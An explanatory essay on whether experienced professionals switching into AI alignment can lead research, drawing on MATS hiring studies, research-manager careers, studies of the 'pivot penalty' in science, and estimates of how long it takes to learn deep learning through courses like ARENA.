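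| Leading engineering or infrastructure | Building and running the software and computing that experiments need | Technical skill and management | Machine learning tools and what researchers want from them |
| Founding or running an organisation | Strategy, hiring, raising money | Management, reputation and contacts | Who the funders and trusted referees are, and which problems deserve an organisation |

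Real jobs mix these kinds of work, especially in small organisations, where a founder may do all four.

### Setting an agenda

According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide for newcomers, leads on empirical projects need strong research taste and strong knowledge of both alignment and machine learning, but only moderate programming skill. Theorists need even better taste because they get little feedback from reality. Leading empirical projects therefore depends less on programming, a senior engineer's greatest strength, than on research taste and knowledge of the field.

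yams and colleagues were blunter in their 2024 study for MATS. They thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside the field, because people learn to reason about AI safety mostly by spending a lot of time reasoning about it. An outsider could become a useful Iterator, though this might take six months or more of training. Organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers who had little previous exposure to AI safety at all. This ordering comes close to the third view, although it rests on the impressions of people in the field and not on a comparison of how their hires turned out.

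Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of impactful ideas. But the interviewees mostly agreed that the reliable way to spot a good Connector was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks, which few switchers can arrange from a physics department.

### What organisations wanted in 2024

The 2024 study by yams and colleagues began as a check on a claim common in the field, that a shortage of research leadership is the main constraint on AI safety. They found the claim somewhat accurate, but mostly for mid-sized organisations, and even there the ability to work with people often mattered more than grand insights.

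Needs differed by type of organisation. Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted Iterators first and Amplifiers second. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators, then machine learning engineers, while those with ten to thirty staff put Amplifiers ahead of Iterators. Funders of independent researchers preferred Iterators to Connectors because they wanted more proposals on a few promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

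A small organisation usually forms around its founder's agenda, so it has plenty of ideas and needs people to test them. At around twenty staff, it starts to run short of people who can manage. Several growing organisations looked for managers with strong research vision, but found that such vision seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise. They chose people who could cooperate and relied on their existing leaders for research vision.

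One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a good objection. The reply was that the study deliberately covered little of what new organisations would need. The rankings are a guide to vacancies in 2024, and they probably understate how much the field could gain from another good agenda.

By the 2025 interviews for MATS, demand for Amplifiers was growing and organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally assessed this, but the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. He said AI companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones who were also part Connector or at least had extremely good taste. Switchers can therefore still expect openings in the work they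 can learn fastest, but the work they are least prepared for is becoming more valuable.

### Managing researchers

Research management is the best-documented way for an experienced outsider to get a leading job. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, organisations struggle to fill these posts because they want some familiarity with AI safety research, management experience and strong interpersonal skills. People who care about AI safety also tend to want to do research themselves. A good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. This advice came from a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and helps run it, so it is hardly independent of the MATS studies. However, 80,000 Hours reports hearing similar things from other leaders.

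MATS asks applicants for two to five years' experience in some mix of managing projects, managing people, research, policy work and mentoring. Someone with fifteen years in industry easily meets the experience requirement. Applicants must also know the basic ideas about catastrophic risk from AI, but they don't need to have done alignment research. In rare cases MATS lets an exceptional applicant start as a senior research manager, a role that initially involves leading three or four other managers, according to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*.

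Cameron Holmes studied aerospace engineering, then spent about ten years as a product manager in financial technology, where he built data platforms for capital markets and later led a team of product managers. He joined MATS as a research manager in January 2025, taking a substantial pay cut. The move took about 18 months of studying and applying around a full-time job and two young children. He made ten applications without getting an interview. During that time, he also completed a technical alignment project on a BlueDot course. In his old job, he had helped run an internship programme similar to his later work at MATS.

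In *About my Job*, Holmes divides fifteen points among the skills he brings to the role: six for managing people, four for supervising research, three for managing projects and two for life coaching. By this estimate, nearly three-quarters of his strengths are skills that a product manager could have developed in finance. He found he could often help without a deep technical understanding of a project, by asking the fellow about priorities, collaborators and doubts.

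Holmes warns that a manager who gives too much support and too little criticism early on can steer a fellow into running uninformative experiments, and he says that pushing back doesn't come naturally to him. When a reader asked about the skills involved, he added that managers need to understand the field broadly enough to see where each project fits.

He later became a senior research manager and then moved to the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. His new job has the same title but differs significantly from the one at MATS, according to *advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, a post by another research manager. The post argues that people can learn both AI safety and project management on the job, whereas wanting to help others seems innate.

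Holmes is one case, and most of the account is his own, but the MATS staff page describes many similar careers. One research manager has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent twelve years at Google studying how people use its products. Another was an actuary for ten years, and a third has a background in plasma physics and worked on fusion power. A fourth was a senior software developer for 18 years, but she also has a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning, so she had much less to learn than the actuary. Two other research managers have been promoted. A cognitive neuroscientist who had directed research at medical startups is now interim scientific director, and someone who had spent a decade building and leading science teams at Uber became chief of staff.

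These biographies show that MATS hires and promotes senior switchers, but not how many similar people it turned away or whether fellows do better with a manager from industry than with one who came up through alignment.

### Weeks of context, years of judgement

The third view holds only if switchers can learn about the field faster than insiders can learn to manage. The eight interviews about hiring generalists give this some support. Several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks, while professional judgement, outside relationships and organisational experience took years and sometimes decades to build. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to deal with outside institutions. That person picked up the context in weeks and made the organisation much more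 effective.

However, the interviewees worked mostly on governance or on developing the field, and they disagreed about whether research managers could learn so quickly. Someone who runs talent programmes in AI safety has argued that newcomers can take months to learn enough for core work, and often never do. In a small organisation, a programme manager makes strategic decisions almost every week, and people who don't understand the field's priorities tend to get those decisions wrong. Larger organisations can divide the work into narrower jobs, where this lack of understanding does less damage.

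Both estimates could be accurate. An experienced manager might need only weeks to learn to run a good meeting about an interpretability project, but much longer to learn to judge whether the project is worth another three months. Organisations that hire for the first task and let the job grow to include the second could easily be disappointed.

### Engineering and infrastructure

Some senior engineers can lead in their own speciality almost immediately. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* gives two examples of work that may require no machine learning knowledge: building software for neural networks too large to fit on one graphics processor, and reorganising code so researchers can run experiments faster.

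Infrastructure leads also influence research they didn't choose, because researchers run more of the experiments that are easy to run and take few resources. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, commenting on the 2024 MATS study, said that one of the team's major papers would have been impossible without engineers who solved very hard technical problems. But the engineers could have solved those problems without knowing which feature of the model most deserved study.

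A leader's original training can be in a distant field. The person who leads research computing at MATS, managing the hardware and cloud services that fellows use, trained as a physician and spent four years on cardiology research. Before joining MATS, he also worked as a robotics engineer and on models that combine images and text.

### Founding and running organisations

80,000 Hours says people who have managed and grown a team of more than thirty could make a big difference at a leading AI safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. MATS has such an executive, who held senior posts at the bank Monzo and the software security company Snyk while both companies were expanding.

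Kidd took a different route into leadership. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he first managed people professionally at MATS. He had just finished a physics doctorate, but he had also run a student group for several years and taken part in the MATS pilot. After he gave the pilot's organisers a list of recommendations, they invited him to help with the next round. He had little management experience, but he knew the programme and the people running it.

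Founders need such connections more than hired executives do. Kidd said that aspiring researchers can follow a fairly standard path, while founders have no clear one. Founders need references to raise money for a nonprofit, and the field's strategic advisers are often its leading researchers. A software executive with twenty years' experience may know none of these researchers. She would find it easier to run an organisation whose founders already have the funders' trust, or to start one with a technical co-founder who can take responsibility for the research.

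### Does this leave the shortage where it was?

This may disappoint anyone who hoped that switchers would supply new research leads, because the jobs that open to outsiders soonest are mostly ones in which somebody else has chosen the questions. A research manager isn't a research lead in the strict sense, so the third view is optimistic partly because it counts more jobs as leadership. If alignment lacks people who can set agendas, hiring many excellent managers might not reduce that shortage.

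Defenders reply that the managers would give those agenda-setters more time. In the discussion of the 2024 study, one of its contributors estimated that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Many interviewees had reportedly expressed wishes such as fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. Kidd likewise told Haimes that people who run research organisations have more ideas than they can carry out.

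How much of a lead's time a manager can free depends on how the lead spends it. A lead might spend two hours a week with each of six juniors. If half of that time goes on planning, morale and job applications, a manager who takes over those tasks lets the lead supervise twelve people in the same twelve hours. If only a quarter does, the lead can supervise eight. A manager with no feel for the science can't reduce the remaining hours, because juniors still need someone who can tell whether an approach won't work or has only hit a temporary setback.

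The reply also assumes that the existing agendas deserve more people. Kidd thinks several do, and he asks those who dismiss them all how they would recognise a good idea. John Wentworth, who thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems, would presumably see little benefit in speeding up that work. Even Kidd considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. He also said that relatively few MATS alumni have gone into Amplifier roles, so an experienced manager from outside would seldom take a post that a trained alignment researcher wanted.

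## Whether research judgement survives a change of field

The disagreement about senior switchers begins with how well they are likely to choose their first research question in the new field, as when a physicist with ten years of research experience joins an interpretability team.

Nobody appears to have tested whether research judgement survives a move into alignment. But researchers have studied psychologists working on problems outside their speciality, scientists who changed topic and financial analysts who changed employer. None of these groups is much like physicists who move into alignment, and each differs from them in its own way.

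### Designing experiments outside one's speciality

The most direct test is small and more than 25 years old. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) gave psychologists and students an unsolved problem about memory. People remember material better when they space out their study sessions, but specialists didn't know why. Participants received two possible explanations. One was that the context in which people study drifts over time, so spaced sessions link a memory to more varied contexts. The other was that people forget material more slowly if they studied it at long intervals. Participants had 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer, which returned simulated results.

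Four of them were psychologists who specialised in memory, six were social and developmental psychologists who had done little or no work on it, and the other 30 were undergraduates. The six non-specialists averaged 13 years since their doctorates and 36 journal papers each, so they had about as much experience as the physicist.

The outsiders designed experiments much as the specialists did. All ten psychologists referred to the two explanations while designing their first experiment. Among the undergraduates, 64% of those with higher maths scores and 6% of the rest did so while designing any of their experiments. More than a third of the undergraduates, but none of the psychologists, defended a conclusion about at least one explanation with opinion alone. Across ten general skills, such as ignoring small amounts of noise, the outsiders scored as well as the specialists. The undergraduates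 scored far lower, and those with higher maths scores did only slightly better than the others. This suggests that the psychologists had learned these skills by doing research and weren't simply cleverer.

But the outsiders did no better than the undergraduates on three skills that depended on knowledge of memory research. Specialists knew that results in their field often change with the type of memory test, so they tended to vary it. In the simulation, the benefit of spacing disappeared on one type of test, which outsiders were less likely to try. All four specialists worked out that the drifting-context explanation was wrong, but a much smaller proportion of the other participants did.

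A physicist who moves into alignment would probably run clean comparisons in her first week and distrust a small effect, but she might not know what to vary. In the Anthropic fellows' experiment with owls, a preference for owls passed from one model to another only when both had the same base model. Someone new to language models could have run a dozen careful experiments without thinking to change the base model.

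Schunn and Anderson also describe two earlier studies, which suggest that the distance between fields matters. In 1993, Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Those who didn't study the senses worked as systematically as those who did, but specialists rated their designs much lower, apparently because the designs were logical but unlikely to work. In 1983, Voss and colleagues asked academics how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists who studied other regions analysed the problem at length, as the Soviet specialists did, while chemists performed no differently from undergraduates. The chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them.

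Physics is probably further from interpretability than social psychology is from memory research, though physicists do know much of the mathematics. The 1999 study was also so small that the researchers marked differences as notable at p < 0.2, a very lenient statistical threshold. More importantly, they gave participants the problem, both explanations and the six variables, and they list developing research questions among the tasks they didn't test. So the study is decent evidence that habits of doubt carry over to a neighbouring field, but it provides little evidence about choosing a question, the part of taste that a research lead needs most.

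### The pivot penalty

A scientist's papers reflect their choice of questions as well as their skill in answering them. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when scientists move away from their earlier work, using about 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020.

They measured each move from the journals that a paper cites. If *a* is the list of how often a new paper cites each journal and *b* is the same list for the author's papers from the previous three years, then

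pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity between the journals a paper cites and those its author cited in earlier work. It is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if none of the journals overlap. One researcher who had worked on bat viruses and a related coronavirus scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the virus that causes COVID-19. Another, who had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza, scored 0.51 for a paper on COVID-19 vaccines. A third, who had been modelling urban crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. A physicist's first interpretability paper would probably also score close to 0.95.

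Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer. When scientists moved between the database's 22 broad fields, their chance of writing a paper in the top 5% for citations in its field and year fell by about 40%. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots later became published articles, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

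Hill and colleagues also estimated how the penalty changes with experience, using papers from 2010. Their coefficients imply these chances of a high-impact paper:

| Years since first publication | No pivot | Largest possible pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 11.2% | 3.7% |

By this estimate, ten years' experience adds about one percentage point to the chance of a high-impact paper on a familiar topic and nothing on a completely unfamiliar one. An early-career researcher who stays on a familiar topic has a much better chance than a senior researcher who has just switched to a new one. This is consistent with the view that switchers start again as beginners. The figures are rough because they come from fitting straight lines to very varied careers.

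Another of the paper's analyses is more favourable to the physicist. It compared researchers with themselves and included only those who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. For researchers at least ten years into their careers, going from no pivot to the largest possible one meant a loss of 3.1 percentage points, against 5.0 points for those in their first three years. The estimates are too imprecise to show that experienced people lose less, but they give no sign that experience makes the loss larger.

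The penalty appeared in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to write papers with more impact, so the physicist should probably still find collaborators who know interpretability to improve her chances overall. But this evidence gives her no reason to expect them to cancel the penalty.

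Papers far from their author's earlier work tend to combine ideas in ways that are unusual across science. High-impact papers usually ground their unusual combinations in familiar ones, but these papers tend not to. A physicist who applies an unfamiliar mathematical tool to language models could easily write such a paper, which would be original but hard for others in the field to build on.

### Whether moving causes the loss

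People who change field aren't a random sample. Some move because their old research has stalled, and they might have written weaker papers in any field. Others move because they are unusually able and adventurous. The simple comparison can't separate these differences from the effect of moving.

Hill and colleagues compared papers far from a scientist's earlier work with closer ones by the same scientist. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, this reduced the penalty over the full range of pivot sizes from 7.5 percentage points to 4.1, so nearly half the original gap reflected differences between people who pivot more and those who pivot less. The penalty fell further, to 3.1 points, when they compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal. A journal's prestige or readership can't explain that remaining gap.

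They also studied scientists whom outside events had pushed to move. They identified about 165,000 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but hadn't written it, and compared them with a similar number who had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After the retractions, the affected researchers moved further from their earlier work, and their chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Among those who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, it fell by 0.7 points.

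These researchers didn't choose when to move, so the result is better evidence that moving itself does harm. But a retraction also means that some of the work they were building on is unreliable, which could weaken their papers even if they hadn't moved. The physicist doesn't have this problem, because her physics is still true. She also chose to move, and may have waited until she saw a question she could answer.

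*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found the penalty even among much younger switchers, who had little expertise or reputation to leave behind. People who applied for a doctorate in a new discipline were less likely to get in. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. This fits the view that employers overlook good switchers because nobody they trust has vouched for them.

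The switchers who were admitted were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to publish exceptionally influential work. If committees had been unfair to switchers, the ones who got in should have been unusually good, so some of the committees' caution may have been reasonable. But students can leave a doctorate because of poor supervision or a better offer, and a first-year student who has changed discipline has far less research experience than a mid-career physicist.

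### Citations and young fields

This evidence matters less if citations are a poor measure of judgement. A newcomer's paper may go uncited because few people in the field know its author, and a paper on an easy problem can collect hundreds of citations. If Wentworth is right that alignment researchers mostly work on the wrong problems, their citations will go to people who do the same.

The penalty extends beyond citations. Later patents are less likely to refer to papers that move a long way from their authors' earlier work. Patents are also worth less the further they move from the inventor's earlier ones, judging by the change in the company's share price on the day they are issued. Investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is popular with colleagues. Of these findings, the one about patent value is closest to a senior engineer's position, though designing a product differs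 a good deal from choosing a question about how neural networks work.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier draft thought the paper had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer also worried about the timing of rewards and about measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The published paper partly addresses the last two concerns. The penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, and it remains when the measure uses 154 fields instead of journals. But a scientist could spend five unsuccessful years in a new field and then have one idea that makes the move worthwhile, and that idea would hardly change a paper-by-paper average.

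The journal measure also works badly for computer science, where researchers often publish in conference proceedings. Databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so someone can appear to have moved without changing topic. Three small computing fields, including distributed computing, show a slight advantage for bigger moves, although the larger computing fields show the usual penalty. Alignment researchers publish much of their work as conference papers, preprints and forum posts, so the measure would probably work badly for them too.

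Alignment is also a young field, and newcomers may be at less of a disadvantage where nobody has been working for long. The pandemic provides a partial test, because in early 2020 nobody had years of experience with the new virus. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 89.5% of fields among that year's papers on other subjects, but in only 59.5% among COVID-19 papers. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty for COVID-19 research overall, and they judged impact by where papers were published because citations hadn't had time to build up. Some fields also had few COVID-19 papers, which makes their results noisy. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the penalty is less consistent on a new problem.

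Interpretability was perhaps more like this when Neel Nanda entered it, but the physicist is arriving later in its history.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) gives outsiders more reason for hope. After an eminent life scientist died early, their collaborators published less in the scientist's area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more there, drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders can evidently choose good questions, and established leaders may discourage them from trying. The physicist might therefore do better on a problem that no prominent researcher has claimed. But the outsiders in this study were entering areas of the life sciences, so many probably had less to learn than she does, and they presumably entered when they saw an opening.

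### Colleagues and money

Part of what looks like a person's judgement may come from the people around them. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda followed research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed employer performed worse immediately and for at least five years, even though they were still analysing securities. The published version found that those who moved between equally capable firms recovered after two years, while those who joined a better firm or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

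If her career followed the same pattern as the analysts', a physicist who set up her own group without bringing any colleagues would fare worst. She would lose less by joining a strong interpretability team, where colleagues could tell her that a promising idea had already failed. The comparison with analysts can't show how much she would lose by changing subject as well as employer, and good firms may have hired the analysts who were most likely to keep doing well. But it suggests that a switcher who disappoints in a weak organisation might have shown good research judgement in a better one.

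Money can persuade scientists to change direction, but the price is high. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied US National Institutes of Health grants reserved for particular topics. According to ACSH's commentary on the study, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, he measured a scientist's distance from a topic by how much of the funding call's terminology appeared in the scientist's earlier abstracts. A fairly small shift, one standard deviation, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to a draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract doesn't include this figure but also describes the costs as large.

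Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of a grant differed because of unrelated budget limits. He reports in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019) that winners published more and their work moved closer to the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who pays physicists to try alignment might therefore see many of them return to physics when their grants end.

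None of this measures how well scientists choose questions, and they may be reluctant to move because of their equipment, staff and reputation as much as their expertise. But it suggests that someone who moves to alignment without a large inducement, perhaps for less pay, is unusual. She may have more reason than most to expect success, or she may care so much about the problem that she would move even if she expected to be worse at it. Myers thinks the targeted grants may attract scientists who are more productive, by enough to more than offset the extra cost. If alignment attracts people in the same way, switchers could do well on average even though each loses something by moving.

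I expect the physicist to stay as sceptical as she was in physics but to choose noticeably worse questions at first. The evidence that scepticism carries over comes from a handful of psychologists, and the evidence that the choice of questions suffers comes mostly from citations. Neither shows how quickly her choices would recover, which matters most to an organisation deciding when to let her lead.

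### A study that would settle it

A useful study would follow three groups over the same years: senior switchers, beginners who start alignment research at the same time, and researchers with at least five years in alignment. Switchers might look good next to beginners simply because they are older and more practised, so the study would also need the experienced alignment researchers. It would still need the beginners to show whether switchers were ahead of an ordinary newcomer.

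Beginners rarely choose their own projects, and employers give that freedom first to people who seem to have good taste. The study would therefore have to pay every participant to run one project a year on a question they chose themselves. Before starting, they would write down the question, why it mattered, what they expected to find and what would make them stop. They could have help with the code, so a physicist still learning to train models wouldn't look like a poor judge of questions.

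Two years after each project ended, judges who didn't know who had run it would decide whether the question had been worth asking. Some judges should come from outside alignment, in case insiders favour their own kind of problem. The study should also record whether another team reproduced the result and whether anyone used it to test or change a real AI system. Mentors' ratings would also be useful, but mentors know who they are rating.

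Five years of projects would be about right, since the star analysts' decline lasted at least that long. If seniority carries over, switchers should match the veterans almost from the start, and if it doesn't, they should match the beginners and improve at the same pace. Nanda hopes that experienced researchers relearn faster, in which case switchers might start near the beginners and catch up with the veterans in two or three years.

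The study would need more participants if the difference between veterans and switchers were smaller. Suppose 30% of the veterans' questions prove worthwhile and 15% of the switchers' do. With five projects each, and allowing for some similarity between one person's projects, about 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the switchers' figure were 20%, the study would need about 80 people per group. The field is so small that several organisations would have to recruit together over a few years to find enough participants.

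They would also have to track people who leave. A switcher who returns to physics after 18 months because her projects failed should still count. Including only those who stay would make the group's judgement look better than it was.

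## How long it takes to learn deep learning

A physicist who joins an interpretability team also has to learn to train neural networks and examine what they compute. Published estimates of how long this takes vary widely. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer*, describe how Daniel Ziegler got an engineering job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation. He had dropped out of a machine learning doctorate that might have taken six years.

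Both figures are reasonable, because people learn different things in six weeks and in six years. To run a standard experiment, someone has to get a published method working on a model and tell whether the output makes sense. Original work takes more, because they have to answer a new question well enough that other researchers use the result. To judge other people's projects, they have to be right more than half the time about whether a colleague's half-finished work deserves another three months.

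People who estimate how long this takes often don't say which of these milestones they mean. The view that seniority carries over from another field assumes that deep learning is much quicker to learn than research ability. Most of the evidence for that assumption is about learning to run standard experiments, but a research lead spends much of the week judging projects.

### What a switcher has to learn

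Current courses teach most of these subjects in roughly this order, though people keep learning the last two for as long as they do research.

1. Python and PyTorch. Alignment researchers write most of their code in Python, and PyTorch is the usual library for building and training neural networks.
2. Training a network. The learner writes a loop that measures the network's error on some examples, works out how the error depends on each weight, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it.
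3. The transformer. Almost all language models have this design, in which a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one.
4. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, while reinforcement learning rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check.
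5. Interpretability tools. Researchers use probes to test whether a simple classifier can read a fact from a model's internal activity, and activation patching to copy activity from one run into another and see whether the behaviour changes.
6. Experimental design. Researchers compare a method with simpler ones, change one thing at a time and look for duller explanations of an exciting result.
7. The literature. A newcomer needs a rough idea of what people have tried and a thorough knowledge of the few papers closest to their own project.

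No survey seems to have recorded how much of this each kind of switcher already knows. Individuals vary a good deal, but their usual training suggests something like this:

| Subject | Physicist | Neuroscientist | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and PyTorch | Often Python, rarely PyTorch | Often Python, sometimes PyTorch | Python or something close to it, rarely PyTorch |
| Training a network | The mathematics, seldom the practice | Sometimes, after modelling brains with networks | Rarely |
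| The transformer | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, even if they use language models every day |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Rarely | Sometimes the theory, from studying reward | Rarely |
| Interpretability tools | The linear algebra behind them | Similar methods for reading brain recordings | Rarely |
| Experimental design | Usually | Usually | Partly, from testing and debugging |
| The literature | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

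In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave thinks that strong software engineers can typically learn to turn a research idea into a working model, but that this style of development is very different and takes time to get used to. He expects the transition to be easier for people who have done numerical programming, have an aptitude for applied mathematics and are used to messy code. Many physicists and neuroscientists fit that description better than an engineer who has spent fifteen years maintaining clean code.

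### Running a standard experiment

The best-known early estimate comes from *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), an 80,000 Hours guide that accompanied the interview with Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain. According to the guide, people who already knew the basics needed at least 200 hours of focused work to learn to implement and debug machine learning algorithms.

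Ziegler's six weeks would come to 240 hours at 40 hours a week. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning, spending about two hours on each, and wrote their own versions of a handful of the main algorithms. They spent two to ten days on each algorithm, testing it on a very easy task before trying harder ones such as Atari games. In one case they kept fixing bugs until their version performed nearly as well as OpenAI's. By the end, Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into running code, though he wished he had spent a little longer on the fundamentals.

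He had advantages that most switchers lack. He was already a strong software engineer, he had started a doctorate in machine learning, and the head of OpenAI's safety team had advised him on what to study. He also learned only what the job required, which in 2018 didn't include language models.

Some engineers can skip learning deep learning. 80,000 Hours said in 2018 that some engineering jobs on safety teams required no machine learning experience. Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 career guide gave similar advice about infrastructure work.

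Neel Nanda gives a more recent figure for interpretability in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, which he last updated in September 2025. He assumes that readers know basic Python and introductory machine learning. He advises them to spend at most a month, which he defines as about 200 working hours, on the essentials, and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They can look things up or get a language model to help with the code, provided they can correctly explain the core of each technique to a friend.

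80,000 Hours and Nanda both give a figure of 200 hours, but 80,000 Hours meant it as a minimum and Nanda means it as a limit. He thinks academics in particular waste months reading papers before they write any code. His readers may still be shaky after 200 hours, and he expects them to learn the rest by doing research.

The most detailed recent data come from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp in London. Its ninth programme began on 5 October 2026 and lasts five weeks. According to ARENA, the optional first week covers PyTorch and the training of simple networks. Participants then build their own version of GPT-2 and study interpretability, before spending a week on reinforcement learning and another on testing what language models can do. They spend the last week on a small research project. Applicants must already code well in Python and know some linear algebra,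 calculus and probability, and those admitted have about eight hours of preparation.

ARENA surveyed the 26 people who completed its eighth programme in June 2026. Twelve of them held doctorates or were working towards one, in fields that included neuroscience and particle physics. Only four had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. They rated their own competence out of ten before and after, and estimated how long it would have taken them to learn each week's material alone:

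| One week of teaching | Rating before | Rating after | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluating language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The participants' estimates add up to 9.6 weeks of private study to learn what the programme taught in four. These are guesses, since the participants hadn't tried learning the material that way, and ARENA did not report testing their skills at the end. It chose them from 571 applicants, partly with a coding test, so a typical switcher might well need longer. Even in this group, some people got only about halfway through the interpretability material. One participant thought the programme wasn't much faster than private study but gave them the structure and motivation to get through the subject.

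The participants' jobs are a weaker guide to how quickly the training makes someone employable, because the six who had full-time AI safety posts lined up had all accepted offers, or at least had them confirmed, before the programme began. Another six were in the middle of applications, two of which ARENA credits to the programme. After the previous programme, ARENA counted four people in hiring processes, one as a direct result of attending, and 24 more who were applying or planning to.

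Someone with a good technical background who studies full time can therefore probably learn to run a standard experiment in one to three months. Andy Jones guessed roughly the same when he told an engineer to allow a few months. This supports the optimists' claim as far as running standard experiments is concerned.

### Two hundred hours around a job and a family

Few senior people can study full time. The 200-hour minimum given by 80,000 Hours takes 5 weeks at 40 hours a week, but 20 weeks at 10 hours a week.

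An engineer with a full-time job and two small children might study for two hours on each of two weekday evenings and for six hours on Saturday, while her partner looks after the children. If she loses one week in five to illness, holidays and deadlines, she averages eight hours a week and needs 25 weeks, or nearly six months, to complete 200 hours of study.

That is the minimum. If the ARENA participants had 40-hour weeks in mind, their 9.6 weeks come to 384 hours, which would take her 48 weeks at eight hours a week. Cameron Holmes, who also had a job and a family, took about 18 months to move to MATS.

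The engineer may also learn less from an hour of study in the evening than she would in the daytime, because she is tired and has to remember where she stopped. If a training run fails just after she goes to bed on Tuesday, she may not fix it until Thursday, whereas a full-time student would fix it on Wednesday morning. But spaced study helps memory, and her experiments can run while she is at work.

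A switcher could also do some of the studying at work. 80,000 Hours suggested asking a manager for a day a week to find out whether machine learning could improve an existing project, or joining a large company's internal training scheme. A day a week would double the engineer's study time, though her employer would presumably choose the project.

ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but offers no stipend, so anyone with a job needs five weeks of leave and a family that can spare them. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes an alternative for people who can't leave their jobs or families for months. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in the Asia-Pacific region. In the paper, TARA reports that 90% of its first group finished and that 15 of the 19 graduates became more motivated to pursue careers in AI safety.

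The high completion rate suggests that people can fit the course around a job, but it doesn't measure how much they learned. Fourteen eight-hour Saturdays come to 112 hours, compared with 200 hours in five 40-hour weeks. Participants must either learn less than they would at ARENA or study a good deal at home.

### Completing original work that others use

After the throwaway projects, Nanda advises people to work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint and starting another unless it looks truly promising. Someone who follows his advice full time reaches this stage after about six to eight weeks. He sensibly sets no date for finishing a first real piece of research, since that depends largely on how soon a project turns out to be worth continuing.

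The fastest learners are some of Nanda's MATS fellows, who publish a paper within a few months. But they passed a competitive selection, do research full time, and have a mentor who presses them to abandon projects that aren't working. A switcher working alone might take months to decide to abandon such a project.

Nobody seems to have recorded how long newcomers take to produce work that others build on, so the time to a first paper is only a rough substitute. A published paper may be wrong or of no use to other researchers. Nanda says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. He also points to an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which a second committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights.

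If two months of preparation and four months of supervised research are enough, a strong full-time switcher could finish a first piece of original work in about six months, or 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week. An engineer who averages eight hours a week would take two and a half years.

By then, researchers might have lost interest in her question, since Nanda says fads in interpretability last only a year or so. Someone studying at weekends can learn to run standard experiments, but she probably needs to do research full-time, such as through a fellowship, to finish original work while it still matters.

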